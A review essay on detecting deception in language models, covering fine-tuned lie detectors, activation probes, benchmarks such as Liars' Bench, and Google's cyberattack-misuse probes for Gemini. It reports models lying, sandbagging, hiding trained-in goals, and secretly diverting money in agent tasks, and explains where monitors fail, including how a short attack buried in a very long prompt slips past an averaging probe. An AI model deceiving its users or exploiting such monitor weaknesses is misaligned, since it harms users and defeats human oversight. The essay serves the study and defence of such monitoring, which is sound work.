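Hopkins and colleagues built lie detectors by fine-tuning (further training) models from Google's Gemma-3 family. Each training example was a transcript ending with a question such as "Did you lie?", which the model had to answer with A for yes or B for no. Half the examples were lies. Each detector was a retrained copy of the model that had produced the transcripts, and models can be biased when they judge their own actions.

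| Detector | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 before fine-tuning | kinds of lie used in training | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3 after fine-tuning | kinds of lie used in training | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3 after fine-tuning | new kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 |
| Gemma-3-27B with a prompt only | range over lie types and prompts | 0.46–0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B with a prompt only | its own transcripts | 0.98–0.99 |

On new kinds of lie, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat the same models given only a prompt, and larger models given a prompt often did better than either. The comparison with Qwen3-235B is rough because the two models judged different transcripts. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap in performance between familiar and new kinds of lie. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples and did not carry over to new kinds of lie.

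Transfer depended on how similar two tasks looked. A detector trained on false denials of ability in ASCII tasks also worked well on deliberately bad chess, another task where the model hides what it can do (sandbagging). Training on one form of sycophancy helped with others. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, even though both came from the same benchmark, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly detect sandbagging. A random split can put the ASCII tasks in the training set and the chess tasks in the test set, so testers need to leave out similar tasks together, as Fomin did with categories of attack.

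The prompt may also reveal the label. In the study's chess example, the honest answer follows a prompt about a strong chess program, and the lie follows the threat of deletion. A detector could classify both correctly by recognising the threat.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and in 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a role prompt. The researchers then put true and false answers after the same role prompt. One probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, while another's stayed at about 0.90.

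### Asking in the third person

Hopkins and colleagues also compared ways of asking models about a lie without fine-tuning them. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether the assistant in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?". The researchers suggest that a model in the middle of a role-play avoids breaking character, and that asking about someone else prevents this.

However, the prompts differed in more than the pronoun. The basic third-person prompt asked for a written rationale and a score from 1 to 100, while the basic self-report prompt allowed only a single-letter answer. Writing out reasons may improve the answer whatever the question. The third-person prompt also left out the system message (the operator's instructions to the model) and the definitions of lying, which should have made the task harder. Two longer prompts with detailed definitions were more alike,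 since both asked for reasons, but their answer formats still differed. The self-report prompts also weren't purely first-person, since they began by telling the model to decide whether "the assistant lied".

The result is already useful for choosing among these four prompts. To find out whether the third person itself helps, researchers would have to change "you" to "the assistant" and nothing else.

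### How reliable the labels are

At first the researchers labelled lies automatically, for example by checking whether a model's answer moved towards the user's opinion. But some models change their answers at random, and this method counted random changes towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about 25% of them, mostly for sycophancy and self-sycophancy. For self-sycophancy, 46% of the labels were unstable.

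To choose a judge, the researchers compared five models with one human annotator, Khullar, who is also an author of the study. GPT-5 did best:

| Category | Examples | GPT-5 agreed with Khullar |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 10 |
| Sandbagging | 10 | 9 |
| Off-policy lies | 10 | 9 |
| Factual lies | 10 | 8 |
| Unfaithful reasoning | 10 | 7 |
| Games | 10 | 6 |
| Tool use | 5 | 4 |

In total, GPT-5 agreed on 53 out of 65 examples, or 82%. The samples are so small that even ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. GPT-4o agreed on 51, so GPT-5 was chosen because of a two-example difference. Picking the best of five judges on these same examples also slightly inflates its agreement rate, just as choosing a probe's layer on the test data inflates the probe's score. Self-sycophancy, which had the least stable labels, is missing from the comparison. The published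 table also has errors, including 78.3% agreement for one judge on ten examples, which is impossible.

Agreement between Khullar and GPT-5 would not show whether a model knew its answer was false. GPT-5 was told to ignore intent and call a statement a lie if it conflicted with the evidence or the known answer, with an exception for honest mistakes. If a chess puzzle offers two moves and the model guesses both times, it will be right when asked neutrally and wrong under pressure in a quarter of cases. This looks exactly like sandbagging, and even a careful reader might label it a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues reduced this risk by asking each neutral question five times and keeping only questions that the model answered correctly and consistently. A model that guesses between yes and no gets five right in a row about 3% of the time.

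### How much of the failure could be label failure

Label errors that have nothing to do with the detector's score pull its AUROC towards 0.5. If α is the share of labelled lies that are really honest, and β is the share of labelled honest answers that are really lies, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If GPT-5 was wrong as often as it disagreed with Khullar, about 18% of the time in each class, even a perfect detector would score only 0.82. A measured score of 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds of lie would then correspond to a true score of 0.82 to 0.90.

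But with so many random errors, the fine-tuned detectors could not have scored 0.95 on familiar lies. That score requires α + β to be at most 0.10. If the labels for the new kinds of lie were equally accurate, the true AUROC on them was at most 0.78, and random errors would explain two or three points of the 20-to-25-point gap.

Systematic labeling errors could explain more of the transfer failure. If GPT-5 wrongly called every switch to the user's opinion a lie, a detector trained on sycophancy would learn that rule and score highly, but the rule would be useless for chess. The 0.95 therefore measures agreement with GPT-5, and there is no formula for the largest share of the failure that could come from mistakes the detectors learned from its labels.

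Two results suggest that bad labels are not the whole explanation. Sandbagging was the hardest kind of lie for detectors trained on other kinds, yet Khullar's labels matched GPT-5's on nine of its ten examples. Qwen3-235B also matched the labels almost perfectly without training, so they can't be arbitrary. Two large models may still make the same mistakes, especially when both work from the same definitions. Researchers could check the labels directly with fairly little work. People who hadn't seen GPT-5's labels could relabel a few hundred examples of each left-out kind of lie, with the neutral answers in front of them, and the researchers could rescore the existing detectors against the new labels.

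### Three explanations

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. One is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the unfaithful-reasoning setting, the star determines the choice, and the model then writes an explanation based on the question. If the process that writes the explanation gets no information from the one that made the choice, the model isn't concealing anything, and fine-tuning can't teach it to report a cause it can't detect. This fits the finding that some detectors missed unfaithful reasoning even after training on it. But the star is visible in the transcript, so a detector could find it there without introspection.

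A model that is unsure of its answer may adopt the user's opinion because of how the question is framed, so some responses labelled as lies may not be intended to mislead. A detector trained on such cases learns to detect agreement rather than lying. The unstable self-sycophancy labels support this explanation, though a badly defined category could also make them unstable.

The researchers also suggest that pressure may change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer may believe the packaging story while playing the part. Its answer would then contradict its earlier belief without being a lie, and a detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise changes of context. This would explain why factual lies and role-play have so little in common.

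All three explanations are guesses, since the study did not examine what happens inside the models. If models lack access to their own reasons, an outside monitor could do better. If lies are reflexes, or if beliefs change with the context, the labels are wrong and no detector can fix them.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks had already found in 2025 that lie detectors do badly on unfamiliar lies. Their benchmark, Liars' Bench, contains lies and honest answers that four open-weight models produced in seven settings. The settings vary in why the model lies and in what the lie is about. *Telling FIBS* and Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe six of them:

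| Setting | Lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model follows an instruction to deceive the user about a simple fact |
| Convincing game | It follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
| Soft trigger | After special training, it answers wrongly if the prompt opens with, say, a man's first name |
| Gender secret | After special training, it denies knowing the user's gender, which affects its other answers |
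| Harm pressure, choice | It gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it otherwise answers correctly |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | It denies knowing how to do something hazardous |

Detectors that work in one setting often fail in another, and some do worse than guessing. When Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of lie and tested them on false denials of hazardous knowledge, most had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19, where 0.5 is chance. These probes tended to score the false denials as more honest than truthful answers. The lies were still detectable, since a probe trained on half the false-denial examples reached about 0.95 on the other half.

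Liars' Bench also has label problems. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked the answers marked as correct in the multiple-choice harm setting, using a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. On transcripts from Llama-3.3-70B, the check contradicted 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones. If all of these were random errors, a perfect detector would score only 0.77. Moustafa and colleagues' results on a different model, Mistral-Small, fit this estimate. Their probes scored 0.75 to 0.82 when trained and tested within that setting, compared with 0.94 or more in the other three settings they used. Bad labels could account for much of a poor score in this setting, though it may also be harder than the others.

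### Why strategic deception is so hard to label

Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. They compare it with deception among animals. A stick insect fools predators with its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. It takes experiments to distinguish strategic deception from a trained habit. For example, a dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly no longer believes it, habit is the more likely explanation.

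Experiments on lying in language models are hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which it was a guard hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini assured the president that all was well, but it wrote its reply like a scene from a novel and described its own posture. When asked who was likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. Once told that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. But when a prompt said that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed what it believed. A test that compares a model's answers with those it gives to neutral prompts would label both the guard's assurance and the claim to be Qwen as lies, even though the first may be fiction and the second may be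 sincere.

They discuss five ways around the problem and conclude that none is enough by itself.

**Testing for known falsehoods.** A detector can look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Liars' Bench, Hopkins and colleagues, and Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, all take this approach. Such lies are easier to collect, but the tester still has to know what the model believes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) partly addresses this by testing the model's knowledge first. Before a customer-service model talks to a customer, the researchers show it the company's policy and the customer's record and ask, for instance, whether the customer is owed a refund. If the model then tells the customer that no refund is owed, they score this as deception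 only if it had answered their question correctly. That rules out ignorance, though the model's belief could still change during the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a lie as anything that contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, even when the model is playing a role. This makes their labels clearer, but they include statements that most people would call acting.

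One way to label answers as honest or deceptive is to read the chain of thought that many models write first, where they sometimes state that they intend to deceive. These labels are fairly reliable for current models. But a deceptive answer is labelled honest if the model doesn't write down its intent, so a detector that only recognises written plans would get a perfect score.

**Training a belief into the model.** Fine-tuning changes what a model does, but testers must check whether it also changed what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that hid something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only training examples where the reasoning stated the belief. They then gave the models new tasks, such as a translation into French whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Their best pair of models acted on the hidden belief in 78% of such cases, compared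 with 49% for a comparable Liars' Bench model. Three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They point out that this is circular, because testers can prove that a model is lying only if they already have some way of detecting the lie. The hardest lies to detect are therefore left out of the test.

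Marks, Nanda and their co-authors (2026) study falsehoods that researchers did not plant, using Qwen3 models that their Chinese developer trained to censor political topics. The models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they seem to have the knowledge. These falsehoods are more realistic than planted ones, but they may still be trained reflexes. Detectors can do much worse when no prompt asks for a lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors separated prompted lies from true answers with an AUROC of 0.90 or more, but reached only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous lies. The paper describes the spontaneous lies as subtle, which may account for part of the difference.

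A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can test it without examples of strategic deception, which are lacking. A developer would want such a test before pausing a model's deployment because of a detector's alarm.

### What a held-out test can still show

A held-out test can still refute a general claim. The claim that a detector recognises when a model contradicts its own beliefs is false if the detector misses deliberately bad chess moves by a model that reliably finds the right move in other conditions. This holds whether or not the bad play was strategic. The test needs reliable labels only for the held-out behaviour, which are easier to get than proof of intent.

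A good result supports a narrower claim, worded to match what the grader checked. If the detector does well on lost luggage after training on cancelled flights, the airline could say that it flags replies that contradict the bookings. To claim that it flags replies that contradict what the assistant knew, the airline would also have to show that the assistant had seen the relevant booking and could report it correctly when asked neutrally. To claim that it detects intent to mislead, the airline would need evidence that the assistant's replies depended on what it expected the customer to believe, which neither the bookings nor a neutral question provides.

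## Deception probes moved to new scenarios

The fine-tuned lie detectors answer a question about a transcript. A probe takes a model's activations as input, so it might detect an intention that the transcript doesn't reveal. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained linear probes for this purpose on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

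1. Take a true statement, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Ignore the last five tokens, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.
4. Train the probe to tell from the activations on the remaining tokens which instruction the model received.

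The two replies are identical, so the probe can't rely on vocabulary. Apollo hoped the remaining difference was the model's intent to deceive. It then tested the probes on very different material, including a model playing characters with a reason to lie, a model concealing insider trading, and a model deliberately doing badly on a test. The AUROC was 0.96 or higher. But the probes sometimes flagged honest replies, and later researchers found that the probes often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

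### Deception in the prompt or in the answer

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of training pairs on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five probes on 80% of 306 true facts, and three had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other 20%. They then tested the probes on two held-out domains.

| Test set | Examples | Same in both versions | Different | Best AUROC |
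|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | 54 | question and answer | information in the system prompt | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying | 742 | system prompt and question | answer | 0.706 |

The probes worked almost perfectly on AI Liar but so poorly on Roleplaying that a developer who tested only on Roleplaying would probably abandon them. Testing only on AI Liar would lead a developer to think they worked almost perfectly in new scenarios. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the results differ because AI Liar resembles the training data. In both, the prompt determines whether the same reply is deceptive, whereas in Roleplaying the deception is in the answer itself.

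From the pairing, we can work out how a detector that doesn't track deception would score. Suppose it responds only to the prompt. Each Roleplaying prompt appears once with an honest answer and once with a deceptive one, and the detector gives both the same score. The honest and deceptive examples therefore have identical sets of scores, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. On AI Liar, the same detector could reach 1.0. A detector that responds only to the answer would score exactly 0.5 on AI Liar and could reach 1.0 on Roleplaying.

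The 0.992 on AI Liar is therefore no evidence that a probe can recognise a false answer. The 0.706 on Roleplaying is better evidence than it looks, because a probe could not have reached it while ignoring the answers, though it may have detected tone instead of dishonesty. Combining the two test sets hides this difference. The best combined AUROC was 0.722, but 87% of the pairs used to compute a combined AUROC come from within Roleplaying.

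Bajwa and Poesio did not test their explanation. They mention model size as another possible cause, since Apollo's probe on the 70B model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. But size may not be the only difference, because Apollo also had the 70B model write its own Roleplaying answers.

A crossed test would settle whether a probe compares the answer with what the model was told. For the airline, it would need four kinds of example in equal numbers:

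| | Reply: "I cancelled it" | Reply: "I couldn't cancel it" |
|---|---|---|
| Model was told that the cancellation succeeded | true | false |
| Model was told that it failed | false | true |

Each prompt and each reply now occurs equally often in true and false reports. A detector that responds only to the prompt, only to the reply, or to the sum of the two will score 0.5. To do better, it has to respond to the mismatch between them.

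### Instructions to lie and successful lies

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found more direct evidence that these probes respond to the prompt. Google's Gemma 3 models, in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions under an instruction to be honest and again under an instruction to give false answers. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies at all, because the model gave the correct answer anyway. A probe that detected false statements should have done worse on these. It didn't:

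| Model | AUROC when the model lied as told | AUROC when it answered correctly anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The two groups together contain 400 examples for each model, but by Kumar's description the test set should have only 200 deceptive ones, so it is unclear which examples each group includes. Still, the scores are so close that a mistake in the counts would probably not change the conclusion.

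Kumar concludes that the probes detected the model's state under a deceptive instruction, whether or not a lie followed. That state could be an intention to deceive. Someone who tries to name the wrong capital and accidentally names the right one still meant to mislead. But the probes may only distinguish one kind of prompt from another, and Kumar's data fit both explanations. Adding prompts that mention deception without asking the model to deceive, such as a request to explain how con artists work, would help separate the two explanations.

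This difference matters for the airline because nobody instructs its assistant to lie about cancelled flights. A detector that only picks up instructions to lie would miss any lies the assistant told about them.

### Why an AUROC below 0.5 is not guessing

Probes can fail to transfer in two ways, and averages tend to hide the worse one. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one of Apollo's three scenario datasets averaged an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on other examples from the same dataset. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468.

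That average is close to what guessing would produce, but five of the 30 tests scored far below it. In those five, a probe trained on role-playing had to detect sandbagging, and the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273. Their standard errors were at most 0.016, so even the highest result is at least 14 standard errors below 0.5, too far to be explained by chance. The other 25 tests average about 0.52.

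A detector that guesses has no information about which reply is the lie. A detector with an AUROC of 0.157 has quite a lot, but uses it backwards. It gives the honest reply the higher score in 84% of pairs. Reversing the sign of every score S would turn it into a fairly good detector:

AUROC(−S) = 1 − AUROC(S)

The operator would have to know that the sign needs reversing, which takes labelled examples from the new domain. Experience with other models is not a safe guide. Kumar trained probes on instructed lies and tested them on examples from MASK, where a model's answer contradicts its own belief:

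| Gemma 3 model | AUROC on MASK | AUROC with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.217 | 0.783 |
| 4B | 0.215 | 0.785 |
| 12B | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 27B | 0.147 | 0.853 |

An operator who had learned from the two smaller models to reverse the scores would have ruined the probe on the 12B model.

A shortcut can cause such a reversal. Suppose that in the airline's training chats, the assistant pads false reports with long apologies and keeps honest replies short. If it later apologises at length when it honestly admits a failure, a probe that learned to recognise apologies will score the honest replies higher for deception. Something similar may have happened between role-playing and sandbagging, though nobody has identified the cause. The role-playing examples are free conversation and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, and even on the 1B model, a probe trained on sandbagging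 separated new sandbagging examples almost perfectly.

A detector that guesses wastes the time of the people who check its alarms, while one that scores honest replies as more deceptive than lies directs them to the honest replies and leaves most of the lies unread. Testers should therefore report results for each combination of training and test set separately.

### The information a probe fails to use

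A probe's bad score in a new domain could mean the model's activations contain nothing useful there, or the probe uses the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find out which. They trained a probe on the Roleplaying dataset with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets from Apollo. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when the model reported on its trades, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

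They then broke the activations down into principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most across the training data. Probes trained on the new datasets using only the top 100 components scored 0.869 to 0.950. These components therefore held the information needed to detect deception in the new datasets, but the Roleplaying probe had learned to weight them in a way that didn't suit the new data.

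Yoo and Skapars next looked for a smaller set of components that would work everywhere. One method picked them using labelled examples from the new dataset, though the probe's weights still came from Roleplaying. The other used no data from the new domain. Instead, a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast and rated how well it would apply elsewhere.

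| Test set | All activations | Components rated by a language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that the last column is an upper limit, not a held-out result. The middle column is more useful to a developer, but the improvement on sandbagging is small.

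The 0.606 is also surprising because the lowest reversed result, 0.157, came from the same model, again with a probe trained on Roleplaying and tested on sandbagging. One difference is the layer. The reversed probe used a layer 27.5% of the way through the model, while Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of 32, which had the best cross-domain results in an earlier analysis. If the layer explains the gap, then Yoo and Skapars's probe was weak rather than backwards because its layer was chosen with the help of results from other domains. Kumar's experiments suggest that the layer isn't always the cause, since choosing the layer that suited the new dataset slightly lowered the average score on the 12B and 27B models.

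Yoo and Skapars narrowed their test by having OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the responses into honest, ambiguous and deceptive, then dropping the ambiguous ones. In the airline scenario, this might remove a reply such as "Your booking has been taken care of", which can leave a customer with a false impression without clearly stating anything false. A detector in use would have to score such replies too. Leaving them out probably raises the AUROC, since replies that are hard for GPT-4o may also be hard for the probe. It also removes some of the cases where an operator would most need a probe, because a reader can't classify them from the text alone. Researchers could at least report how many responses they dropped and how the probe scored them.

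### Replies the monitored model did not write

Apollo's training replies were off-policy, so the model never chose to deceive anyone. The tests on the five smaller models had a further problem, because the 70B model wrote all the responses and the small models only processed them. A 1B model may believe a wrong answer that the 70B model gave on purpose. The answer is then labeled deceptive even though the model whose activations the probe reads believes it. These tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a probe could catch the small models' own lies.

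On-policy replies remove that problem, but the domain still matters. Kirch and colleagues, in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), tested probes for eight kinds of behaviour, and the deception probes lost the most performance when the domain changed. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs one comparison that changes only which model wrote the training replies and another that changes only the scenarios.

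### A general probe trained on many falsehoods

The best evidence that off-policy training can transfer to hard new tasks comes from *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, far more than the few hundred facts used to train Apollo's probes. Other models or scripts produced almost all of the transcripts. The researchers labelled a transcript deceptive if its last reply contradicted something the conversation had already established or any competent model knows, without trying to judge intent.

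About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which gives four combinations:

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| true | "Yes" | honest |
| true | "No" | deceptive |
| false | "Yes" | deceptive |
| false | "No" | honest |

Apollo's training pairs lack this crossed design, which prevents a probe from learning the label from either the first answer or the word "Yes" alone.

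The researchers used the same trick in testing. After each step, they asked the model whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, inserted "No" as its reply, and recorded the probe's score. They repeated this with "Yes" and subtracted one score from the other, which cancels anything in the context that raises both scores.

The main tests used AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In one scenario, the agent had to repay friends who had covered a user's holiday expenses, but it also had secret instructions to send $5,000 to someone else. On two collections of such tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best text monitors, which were given the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976 and needed much more computation. The monitored models had written at most 3% of the training transcripts,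 so the probes were trained almost entirely on other models' text but could still detect actions the agents had chosen themselves.

The secret instructions were in the agent's system prompt, so these probes might also have detected the prompt. The test partly controls for this, because steps the agent took before starting the secret task count as harmless even though the prompt was already there. Based on the step counts for the three largest agents, a detector that perfectly identified the secret prompt and ignored everything else would score between 0.81 and 0.85. The probes scored much higher. However, every step after the first harmful one counts as harmful, so a detector that combined the prompt with the agent's progress through the task could also score above 0.85.

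The comparison with text monitors isn't quite fair either. The probes used the activations of a model that had read the system prompt, which the monitors did not see. If an agent turned to sabotage without being told to, its activations would contain no trace of such an instruction.

A judge model labeled each step in isolation. When the same judge was also given the agent's reasoning, its labels matched the earlier ones on an estimated 97.3% of SHADE-Arena steps, so labeling errors caused by the missing reasoning are unlikely to explain the result.

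### The same denial, true or false

Another set of experiments avoids the problem with prompts. The researchers used eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The model could answer "No, I have no such goal" in both cases, so nobody could tell from the text of the answer whether it was a lie. With the model's reasoning removed, the AUROC of the most complex probe was at least 0.90 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately gave wrong answers to mathematics questions in English.

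That last model may not have connected the question with its own behaviour. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the question came after an example of the model getting a mathematics problem wrong. This suggests that a probe can miss a lie when the context doesn't activate the relevant belief.

These results are impressive, but it isn't clear how much the probe contributed to them. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. This simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe, so the follow-up question may explain much of the probe's performance.

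In a third experiment, the probes separated false from truthful answers about Chinese politics with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the researchers calculated the AUROC using only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

### Whether variety explains the transfer

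*Telling FIBS* improves on earlier work with more data, more kinds of falsehood, larger models, more complex probes and a follow-up question. To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of training transcripts fixed and changed the number of families they came from. With 6,000 transcripts, going from one family to several raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.05. With 15,000 or more, it changed the average by at most 0.015. More transcripts helped every kind of probe. But a single family has too few transcripts to fill the larger training sets, so the experiment can't show what 150,000 examples of one kind of lie would achieve.

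A comparison with the best probe from Cooney and colleagues supports the same conclusion. That probe was trained on a model's answers about which country a city is in, and its median AUROC on the seven models was about 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the complex probe in *Telling FIBS*. But simple one-layer probes trained on the broad collection reached medians of only 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Broad training data therefore accounts for at most about 0.11 of the roughly 0.19 gain in AUROC, and other differences between the two studies may explain some of that 0.11.

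Kumar's results on style offer better support for varied training data. Probes trained only on plain text did no better than guessing when the 27B model answered in styles such as a pirate's or a poet's. Probes trained on plain text and four styles averaged 0.983 on four other styles that were not in their training data. But all the lies were of the same instructed kind, so the results show only that variety in style helps with new styles, and don't test whether it helps with new kinds of lie.

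### Several targeted probes

Natarajan and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the failures, arguing that deception is too varied for one detector and that an organisation should decide which kinds it fears and use a probe made for each. They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of training facts for 2.5%. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were similar.

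They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and compared the resulting probes on ten test sets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each test set | 0.797 |

On one part of MASK, the probe scored 0.374 with the original instructions and 0.697 with instructions about lying under pressure. On straightforward lies that the prompt asked for, the original probe scored 0.984, and the best targeted probe improved on that by only 0.001.

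The 0.797 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers ran all the targeted probes on each test set and kept the best score, choosing from 23 sets of targeted instructions, including controls. The result for the best single probe is not cleanly held out either, because they chose that probe using examples from three of the ten test sets, though they did not reuse those examples in the evaluation. They report that targeted probes often beat the original on synthetic data when the kind of deception was known in advance. This is the relevant comparison, but it needs to be repeated on realistic lies.

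These results also don't show that a general probe must fail. The best single probe was trained on only about 200 facts and one pair of instructions, so it was general only in that the researchers used it on every test. *Telling FIBS* used several hundred times as much data, but it did not compare its probes with targeted ones. On present evidence, broad training is the better choice for a developer with a large model and plenty of data. Its results did not depend on picking a different probe for each test, whereas the case for targeted probes rests mainly on choosing the best ones after seeing the results.

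### A test that would separate the two views

A fair comparison would use one model, one kind of probe, the same number of training examples and the same follow-up question for both approaches. For each kind of deception in turn, the researchers would:

1. Remove every scenario of that kind from the training data.
2. Train a general probe on all the other kinds.
3. Give someone who hasn't seen the test data a written description of the missing kind, and have that person write new training examples for it or choose among existing targeted probes.
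4. Fix both probes, then run them once on lies that the monitored model produced itself, with true and false replies crossed so that neither the prompt nor the reply reveals the label.

If the targeted probes outperformed the general probe on most kinds, Natarajan and colleagues would be right that knowing the threat helps. If the general probe matched them, the advantage of 0.797 over 0.721 would seem to come from choosing probes with the test data, or from the single probe's small training set.

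An organisation can also be wrong about which kind of deception to expect. An airline that prepared for false reports of cancelled flights may find its assistant hiding a booking it made by mistake. If the airline often guesses wrong, a general probe could catch more lies overall, even if it is slightly worse on every kind of lie than the probe made for that kind. The researchers should therefore test each targeted probe on kinds of deception it was not made for. They should also run the whole set together and count an alarm from any one probe as an alarm.

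## Misuse probes for Gemini under the conditions of real use

Researchers invented most of the scenarios in which they tested deception probes. But a company that runs a probe on its customers' prompts needs to test it in domains that match what those customers send. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* explains how Google DeepMind chose such domains. Its probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. This is hard because questions about defending a computer system often look almost the same as those prompts. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

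### Test domains taken from the conditions of use

The researchers built nine test sets, each for a kind of prompt that the probe would meet in service.

| Test set | Contents | Similar prompts in training | Similar prompts used to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | coding requests | yes | yes |
| Benign security questions | for example, how a past breach happened | yes | no |
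| Benign security conversations | several turns, never malicious | yes | no |
| Long harmless prompts | coding requests among whole code repositories | no | no |
| Short attacks | requests of under 10,000 tokens | yes | yes |
| Gradual attacks | conversations that turn malicious | yes | no |
| Long attacks | attack requests among whole code repositories | no | no |
| Known jailbreaks | short attacks altered by published tricks | no | no |
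| Story attacks | short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as narratives | no | no |

Even the familiar kinds of prompt involve some distribution shift. The ordinary prompts used in training came from one Google product and those used in testing from another. The researchers also set the threshold on prompts unrelated to coding, then tested it on coding requests.

The largest shift is in length. The long prompts average over 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The researchers made them by adding a short request to a collection of related public code, either at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. This resembles what a programmer might paste into Gemini, but the padding is always code and the attack request is always in one piece, so the test doesn't cover an attack spread across a long document.

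Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the benign security questions. The ordinary traffic apparently counts as harmless because of where it came from. If one in a thousand prompts in that traffic was an attack, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rate the paper reports for one of its probes.

### Why long inputs break a probe

A probe of this kind gives every token a value and combines the values into one score. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in an attack request has a value of +4, and every other token has a value of −1. The probe flags any prompt that scores above 0.

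If the probe takes the average and h is the share of tokens that belong to the attack, then

score = 4h − (1 − h) = 5h − 1.

The request must make up more than a fifth of the prompt to trigger an alarm. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the score is 1.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1, which is what it would be without the request.

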